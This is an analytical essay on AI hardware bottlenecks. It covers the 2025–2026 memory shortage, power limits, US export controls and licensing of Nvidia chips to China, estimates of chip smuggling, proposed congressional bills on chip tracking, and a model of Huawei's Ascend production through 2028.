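Part of the difference comes from area. An HBM die needs room for many vertical connections through the silicon, so the same amount of data takes up more of the wafer. The rest comes from waste. Manufacturers bond eight, twelve or more dies on top of one another, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. Suppose each layer has a 97 percent chance of surviving. A stack of twelve then survives only 69 percent of the time. If HBM also needs twice the area per bit, each usable bit takes 2/0.69, or about 2.9 times as much wafer.

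If a factory that makes 100 units of ordinary memory moves 30 percent of its wafers to HBM, it makes 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 of HBM. Its total output falls by a fifth even though it still runs at full capacity.

AI data centres are also buying more ordinary memory, so HBM is only part of the cause. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, need more general-purpose processors. According to Kiến Thức, AI systems have gone from one such processor for every four AI chips to one for every two, and each needs its own DRAM. By late 2025, ordinary DDR5 memory was so expensive that it earned manufacturers nearly as much per wafer as HBM did. This gave them a reason to charge more for HBM too, since they would lose little by using the wafers for DDR5 instead.

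### Who went without

Makers of phones and computers lost the most. Smartphone shipments fell by about 20 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and personal computer shipments fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million, Kiến Thức reports. The big cloud companies got much of their memory by outbidding other buyers.

For the largest cloud companies, the shortage mainly raises costs. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory takes 47 percent of their capital spending in 2026 and will take 68 percent in 2027. Memory's share of spending is rising along with its price, which suggests that memory is a complement to the rest of a data centre, although some of the spending was stockpiling.

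The forecast for 2027 seems too high. TrendForce also expects total capital spending to grow by 50 percent that year. Together, the two forecasts imply that these companies will spend about 9 percent less on everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment. That would be strange for companies that are buying memory to fill new data centres.

### Power, memory or chip factories?

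Sources in 2026 named different inputs as the bottleneck. Elly Rostoum, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, calls compute the binding constraint on frontier AI. She lists shortages at every stage, from chip factories, packaging and high-bandwidth memory to power stations and grid connections, and argues that electricity increasingly limits the United States. SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030.

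Some of these claims are compatible, since a memory shortage looks like a chip shortage to a developer. But the claims do conflict on whether chips or power are scarcer, and comparing the shadow prices of the two would settle that.

The evidence of scarcity is strongest for memory, where prices rose about fivefold while output barely grew. For power, the evidence is years-long queues for grid connections and the idle chips Nadella described, but there is no comparable price series. The evidence for chip factories is weaker. Rostoum notes that TSMC has kept its capital spending near the top of a $52–56 billion range while warning that capacity remains tight. TSMC may charge its regular customers less than they would be willing to pay, so the lack of a price jump wouldn't prove that it has spare capacity.

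Which input is scarce can also depend on the delivery date. Suppose a company will own 100,000 chips this year and 150,000 next year, while its buildings can power 80,000 this year and 200,000 next year. This year 20,000 chips sit idle for lack of power, but next year the company will have too few chips, so it is right to keep ordering them. This may be why Nadella complained about unused chips in the same week that TrendForce raised its forecast for memory prices. The cloud companies were buying memory for 2026 and 2027, when more of their buildings would be ready.

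The scarce input can also differ by location. A spare building in Texas doesn't help a developer whose chips are in a country without enough power, unless the developer can ship the chips or rent the building. An industry-wide average can therefore hide several binding constraints.

Estimates of the memory shortage also differ. Goldman Sachs, as cited by 聯合新聞網, estimates that DRAM supply falls short of demand by 5 percent in 2026 and 5.9 percent in 2027. *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, Maruccia's summary of a Nikkei report, gives a much larger gap for HBM, with supply meeting only about 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027.

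The same summary gives growth rates that imply a smaller gap. Manufacturers would have to raise output by 12 percent a year for two years to close it. Counterpoint expects 7.5 percent a year, which would leave output only about 8 percent below the target after two years. The 60 percent figure covers HBM alone and may still be right, but it shouldn't be applied to memory in general. A shortage of 5 to 8 percent can multiply prices when customers have no good substitute.

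By November 2026 the pressure on memory supply was easing a little. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10–15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026 and by no more than 5 percent a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It also warned that demand could weaken in 2027 and 2028 because cloud companies in the United States and China faced limits on cash and shortages of other parts, according to HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환*. If demand does weaken, memory could stop being the main limit before anyone builds a new factory.

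### The United States and China

The United States and China are short of different inputs. *The Weakest Link*, an analysis by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds that the United States leads in chips but that China may have the advantage in energy, data and talent. The group published it soon after the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

| Measure | United States | China |
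|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity use, 2024 | 184–231 TWh | 140 TWh |
| Total electricity use | – | About twice the US total |
| Internet users | 316 million | Over 1 billion |
| Copyright lawsuits over AI training data | At least 47 | About 5 |
| New doctorates in science and engineering, 2025 (projected) | About 40,000 | 77,000 |
| Software engineers, 2023 | 4 million | 7 million |

These figures measure how much of each input a country has, not how scarce it is. China's electricity also has to run factories and heat homes. A doctorate in civil engineering adds little to AI research. ARI finds that the United States still led in elite AI researchers, probably the group that matters most, in 2022, the latest year it covers. American platforms such as YouTube and Facebook also collect data from users in nearly every country. ARI acknowledges that reliable data on China is limited and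 that it couldn't properly compare the supply of data-centre engineers or product engineers. It doesn't discuss memory, which was only beginning to run short.

More direct evidence that China is short of chips comes from DeepSeek and Huawei. ARI cites reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek couldn't release its R2 model because it had too little compute to serve many users. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, which CEPA calls a fraction of Chinese demand. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Huawei was aiming to make 600,000 of its best chips, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, but each would still be weaker than Nvidia's latest.

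If China does have spare electricity, it could use every additional chip immediately, so chip restrictions hurt it more.

Both countries compete for the same ordinary memory. South Korean media reported in October 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term contracts for server memory from Samsung and SK hynix, some of them running to 2035, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. (Huawei's supply of HBM is a separate problem, since US rules restrict it.)

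### How long it takes to add supply

A restriction can hurt its target only until the target finds or builds another source. A packaging shortage is among the quicker ones to fix. In 2023, TSMC estimated that it would take a year and a half.

Memory factories take longer. Micron doesn't expect its new ones to "support meaningful product shipments" until 2028, as quoted in PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%*. Deloitte, cited by Rojas, expects no meaningful new capacity before 2029 or 2030. A factory can also open years before it reaches full output. Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese manufacturer, plans to install machines in early 2027 and start production late that year. It aims to make 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 and reach its full 50,000 by the end of 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *南亞科營收好猛！連13月創高 反映DRAM市場需求持續成長*.

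Those times are for companies that can buy the best chipmaking machines, and a country that can't will need longer. Long-term contracts also keep out latecomers. SK hynix's contracts run for up to five years, so a buyer that loses its supplier can't just pay another supplier more for output already promised to other customers.

Buyers can ease a shortage by switching products faster than suppliers can by building new factories. The price of a common type of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, rose from $2.20 in January 2025 to $30.60 in September 2026 and then fell 8 percent in November. HeadTopics reports that customers had switched to other types. AI developers have no equally easy replacement for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

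According to CEPA, getting a grid connection in the United States takes years, and permits add to the delay. A developer can sometimes avoid the queue by generating its own power or moving to a place with spare capacity.

ARI proposes programmes that would train entry-level data-centre technicians within a year, whereas a new research scientist usually needs several years of doctoral study. Companies that need researchers sooner hire them from one another, and ARI mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for top researchers. Such hiring can move a researcher within months, but it doesn't increase the total number of researchers. A country can increase its own number faster by admitting researchers from abroad, which ARI recommends that the United States make easier.

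## US limits on AI chip sales to China

Chinese developers were short of advanced chips, so restricting chip sales targeted the right input. But the US government has had to rewrite the restriction several times because each version set limits on only some features of a chip, and Nvidia designed new products that stayed within those limits.

### What the limits measured

The October 2022 rule banned a chip only if it reached both a processing limit and a data-transfer limit. The processing limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The export rules now call this score total processing performance (TPP). The data-transfer limit was 600 gigabytes per second on the chip's link to other chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, carries out 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and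 its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the rule as a ban on any chip at least as capable as the A100.

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could comply by slowing only the link between chips. It did this with the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 for China. This made training slower, because chips constantly exchange data during training, but engineers could recover part of the lost speed with software that moved less data. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts sales of the two chips at 790,000 before the next rule ended them.

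In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough for a ban. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, to stop sellers from replacing one banned chip with several small ones.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose processing score is about 15 percent of the H100's. Nvidia also restored the fast link between chips, which the rules no longer limited. The rules also didn't limit memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its own memory), which is higher on the H20 than on the H100.

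| Chip | Processing score (TPP) | Link to other chips, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 1,500 | Until October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,300 | No |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,300 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | From 2024, with interruptions |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | By licence in 2026 |

Processing speed matters most in training, while memory bandwidth often limits the speed of inference, when a finished model answers users. The 2023 limit on processing speed therefore restricted training much more than inference, and it became somewhat less effective as developers used more of their compute for inference.

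Nvidia's H20 sold well in China. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year.

### From a ban to a licence

In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, which froze large orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump. By August Nvidia had agreed to give up 15 percent of its H20 revenue in exchange for permission to sell the chip. According to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip* (2025), the Chinese government then banned the H20, citing security risks, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making it.

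On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (2026) lists the conditions. A seller could ship at most half as many chips to China as it shipped to American customers, and the exports could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their own customers, and the US government charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

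The quantity limit was new. Earlier rules applied to each chip separately, so a Chinese company could buy as many permitted chips as it liked, even though many weaker chips can do much of the same computing as a few strong ones.

McGuire had warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but far fewer chips arrived. Reuters reported in November 2026, according to Financial Express, that several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into mainland China.

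Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. That was about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt may have had little effect. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had already been refusing most deliveries.

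### Smuggled chips

Banned chips reach China through resellers in other countries. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory C. Allen said he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the government stopped H800 sales to China. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. Journalists at The Information later interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

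Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers combine scattered evidence in probabilistic models. In a 2025 working paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist used press reports and sellers' online listings. Server listings offered about 1,200 chips each on average, and the listings together implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

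Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so almost all of the uncertainty is about how many more were smuggled. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

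Counting chips instead of performance would make smuggling look much less important. CSIS projected legal sales of 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares chips by peak speed. By that measure, 1.9 million H20s come to only about 285,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the amount of smuggling already documented. This method ignores memory bandwidth, so it understates the H20's value for inference.

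Trade statistics provide an independent check on estimates of smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the H100's original retail price of $44,000, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 73,000 chips, or a ninth of the median estimate for all smuggling routes. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently.

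Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, is the best-known company suspected of sending chips to China. The US Justice Department and Nvidia are both investigating it, and Nvidia says it has found no proof. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025 after Nvidia met obstruction when it tried to inspect some shipments, according to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. At the same hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. Senators reminded him that he had said in a November 2025 interview that the company had found "no diversion", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate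 Banking Committee testimony*.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. But such patterns can't show where the chips were, and Chinese companies could also rent Blackwells abroad.

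### What Beijing's refusals do to the evidence

For most of 2026, Beijing's import policy did more than any American rule to determine how many H200s reached Chinese developers. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Letting them into mainland China would have raised the country's end-2025 stock of AI computing power by nearly a third.

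Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that China was short of chips. They ordered H200s, and smugglers kept finding buyers for chips that came without a warranty or legal protection. The companies and their government seem to value an extra American chip differently. A company wants to train its next model, while Beijing also wants Huawei to have customers.

McGuire, writing before the H200 shipments began, thought Beijing had refused the H20 to bargain for better chips. The US then offered the much better H200, and Beijing restricted that too. This counts against his interpretation, though Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the restriction to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology.

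US controls caused only part of China's chip shortage after mid-2025. Some of it was Beijing's choice, although Beijing might have chosen differently if Washington had never cut off supplies. A further US ban on the H200 would achieve little while Beijing keeps most H200s out.

### Have the limits held China back?

The case that the limits have worked starts with the difference in hardware. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. The chips in the United States were also better on average. McGuire estimates that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, it would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power that year and 2 percent in 2027. His comparison leaves out other chip designers in both countries, and Nvidia sells to the whole world, so it is a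 better measure of the gap between the two suppliers than of the gap in what developers in each country can use.

Sources disagree about whether Chinese chips are catching up with Western ones in quality. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. They also found that memory bandwidth had improved by about 24 percent a year in Chinese chips, compared with 13 percent elsewhere. McGuire compares TPP and forecasts that the gap will grow from fivefold in 2025 to seventeenfold by late 2027. His forecast relies on plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025, and Huawei's plan for 2026 listed chips with a lower TPP than its existing Ascend 910C. Rated speed also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's engineers found that the 910C delivered 60 percent of an H100's performance.

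Chinese developers have said that the chip shortage hurts them. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. When the US government moved to restrict rented chips in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. A company may blame a shortage for failures that have other causes, but developers also chose American chips when they could get them. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

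Critics argue that if the controls worked, China's best models would be much further behind American ones. DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that the rules allowed, and McGuire himself worries about how quickly Chinese laboratories could close the remaining gap.

A rough calculation shows that a large and lasting shortage of chips can produce a lag of only months. McGuire estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. Suppose a Chinese developer always has a third of the leader's training compute and equally good algorithms. It reaches the leader's current level of compute when its own has tripled, which takes ln 3 / ln 4.2 years, or about nine months. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would be 19 months behind. A threefold gap would therefore lead one to expect a strong Chinese model less than a year after its American equivalent. The size of the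 lag alone can't show whether the controls are working, because algorithms, data and the copying of other developers' models also affect it.

CSIS also argues against judging by total chip counts, because a country needs only one laboratory with enough chips to train a leading model. A country with 4.6 million chips can surely put 100,000 of them in one cluster, which would match the largest American training clusters at the time. CSIS expects that pooling chips this way will eventually not be enough, because a single leading model may need millions of chips by 2030.

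China's chips are also hard to pool, because they are spread among dozens of competing developers and many are busy serving users. Huawei's publicly known training runs used only several thousand chips each, according to Blablová and Rahman. The controls seem to have delayed leading models in China and made them more expensive, but not prevented them. Blablová and Rahman largely agree, and expect the extra cost to put Chinese developers at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

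### Do controls create competitors?

Nvidia has long argued that the controls help Huawei by giving it the revenue, experience and users that American companies would otherwise gain in China. Huang told analysts in 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia, was home to about half the world's AI researchers, and should build on American technology so that this technology becomes the global standard. Nvidia and its rival AMD repeated the argument when they lobbied against new restrictions in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in looser controls, but Buchanan, who had no such interest, raised the same worry about chip bans years earlier.

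Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen, as the company warned it would. It was about 90 percent before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that it had dropped to 50 percent. Some decline was inevitable because the US government had banned the sale of Nvidia's best products to China.

McGuire replies that Huawei already sells every chip it can make. It is limited by the number and quality of chips that Chinese factories can produce without the best foreign machines, so when Nvidia loses another sale, a Chinese developer gets no chip at all. He estimates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power per year as Nvidia.

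The reply is convincing for the next few years, but only while the separate controls on chipmaking machines hold. It is weaker for software. Programmers find Huawei's tools unstable and poorly documented compared with CUDA, the software Nvidia has refined for more than 15 years. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their code. Every customer that has to make that move helps Huawei find faults, even if Huawei can't supply many chips yet.

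Beijing's behaviour in 2026 weakens Nvidia's argument further. After the US government allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing blocked them. Removing American controls doesn't give Nvidia access to a market that China wants to reserve for its own suppliers. Nvidia could answer that Beijing decided not to rely on American chips because of the controls, in which case the damage was done in 2022 and a later licence couldn't undo it.

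### Two bills on licences and location

The H200 episode also showed that a president could relax the controls without asking Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit that power. As introduced in the House, it copies the procedure for large arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China and other "countries of concern", and Congress could block a licence in that time by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

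Congress would find it difficult to block a licence by joint resolution. The resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, and a president whose officials want to approve a sale would probably veto it. A fixed ban, once enacted, wouldn't require Congress to pass a resolution against each licence. Maggie Eastland, writing in early December 2026, reports that the bill also aims to bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration could continue to license the H200 because it is a generation older.

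To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether an exported chip is still where it should be. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version accepts software, hardware or physical mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and leaves the choice to the department.

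A "ping" location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the round trip. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer.

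Ordinary network delays also make chips look farther away than they are, so the servers have to be near the data centres they check. A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key could respond from a computer in the approved country while the chip runs elsewhere. An offline chip doesn't respond, which could mean theft or just a power cut. The check also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so it can't detect a Chinese company that rents one in Malaysia.

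Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or come at short notice, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Random sampling works well if inspectors can trust what they see. If 50 of 1,000 servers are missing, inspectors who ask to see 50 chosen at random have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But Allen cites a December 2024 investigation in which smugglers who knew of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. Inspectors who only read labels would then find nothing missing. To detect the swap, they would have to switch on the servers and verify the chips' identities electronically.

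The bill's deadlines would also give smugglers time. In the March version, the basic requirement would take effect up to a year after enactment, compared with 180 days in a May 2025 draft. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. The bill covers chips at the time of export or transfer, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands already in China.

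An industry group that includes Nvidia previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location for US government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, though nobody has yet shown how well the software works when an owner tries to falsify its reports.

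Supporters of both bills attached them to the annual defence bill, together with the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's bill before it passed. The House approved its 2027 version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version had no comparable chip provisions, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the Senate's contained all three measures. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act but didn't endorse the package.

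According to people familiar with the negotiations whom Eastland cites, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the three measures in the defence bill. They said he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed for inclusion, and they expected the final text within days. The measures were not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

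## Memory and chipmaking machines for Huawei's chips

Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so its ability to replace Nvidia's chips in China depends on how many it can produce. The United States and its allies restrict two of the inputs it needs, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines that print chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a model of how much these inputs limit Huawei's production and how that will change by 2028.

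### Why memory limits output

An AI chip needs a processor and memory in nearly fixed proportions. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Huawei can't sell the processor without them.

Processors were scarcer than memory for a while, because SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, struggled to make large dies without defects. Huawei made up the shortfall with more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, obtained in violation of US export controls, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). They expected SMIC to have ample capacity by the end of 2025. They calculated that Huawei could build over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every processor China's advanced factories could make, but that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000.

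Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest that HBM is the scarcest input. Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but according to Patel and colleagues they didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. A government would normally ask first for the input where extra supply would help it most, though Beijing may have thought the other requests were hopeless.

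### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is four times the ceiling given by Jeffrey Kessler, the US export control official. He may have counted only what Chinese factories could make on their own, while many of the 2025 chips contained dies from TSMC.

The model builds the 2026 total from the memory available for each type of chip:

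| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

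Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing rated speeds. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, a ratio of 0.51. The 910C doesn't handle 8-bit numbers natively, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. The 0.79 in the table is the value that makes the rows add up to Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

Nvidia will ship an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the rated performance, so the total rated performance of its output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is still only 6 percent.

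The estimate of 430,000 chips with older foreign memory is the easiest to reconstruct. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the HBM controls took effect. If four fifths went to Huawei, it received 166 million gigabytes. Its production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 122 million, including memory lost when packaging failed, leaving 45 million for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled HBM used in some of the 2025 chips saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

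The smuggling estimates are much weaker. Epoch AI counted any monthly revenue above the usual level at two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold HBM to China as smuggling, then divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

Half of Huawei's 2026 chips don't use HBM. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones. Epoch AI infers this from the production dates and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but reads it half as fast, at 1.6 terabytes per second.

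Huawei limited the damage by designing the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which the model processes the user's whole prompt together. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so slow memory does much more harm. Huawei therefore reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has the same processor but reads memory at 4 terabytes per second.

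This substitution explains why an earlier forecast was too low. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. Their estimate of how many chips could use Chinese-made HBM was close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but Huawei then found another memory for 750,000 more. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models and for large-scale inference. The production figures alone don't show whether that judgment was wrong.

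Huawei also shrank the processor's two dies, from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In an illustration by Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone-chip dies of 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work and 35 percent of the 950's. Because more small dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would produce over three times as many good 950 dies as 910C dies. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports a similar estimate from industry insiders, who put the yield of advanced chips from older machines at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80.

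### What changes by 2028

The stockpile should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make using only Chinese-made HBM. It splits Nvidia's lead into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute each gets per gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Nvidia's lead in total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
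| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | about 0.5% | about 1% |

The third row is the product of the first two. Huawei's disadvantage in memory shrinks by a factor of almost seven, but its disadvantage in compute per gigabyte more than triples, so its share only doubles. Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

The memory gap narrows because CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is moving more of its wafers to HBM, from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to a forecast 100,000 in 2028. The performance gap widens because Nvidia can use TSMC's newer processes and larger packages. Nvidia may also put less memory in each chip because of the worldwide memory shortage, which would raise each chip's compute per gigabyte.

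If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, it would be 2.7 times behind in 2026 but 9 times behind in 2028. Controls on memory account for most of the gap at first, and controls on chipmaking machines account for about half of it later. Epoch AI assumes that HBM still limits the number of Ascend chips in 2028, so an extra gigabyte would let Huawei build more, but it would add far less compute than the same gigabyte would for Nvidia.

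The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory speed. Huawei's chips have slightly more memory bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's 2026 mix, and Nvidia's lead in total memory bandwidth falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. The 1 percent figure therefore overstates the shortage for a country that mostly wants to run finished models.

### What could overturn the forecast

Smuggling HBM on a huge scale would raise Huawei's output but still leave it far below Nvidia's. In an Epoch AI scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it, and its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The scenario also needs SMIC to supply eleven times as many processors. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling that much implausible. In its 2026 estimate, newly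 smuggled memory supports only a third as many chips as Chinese HBM does.

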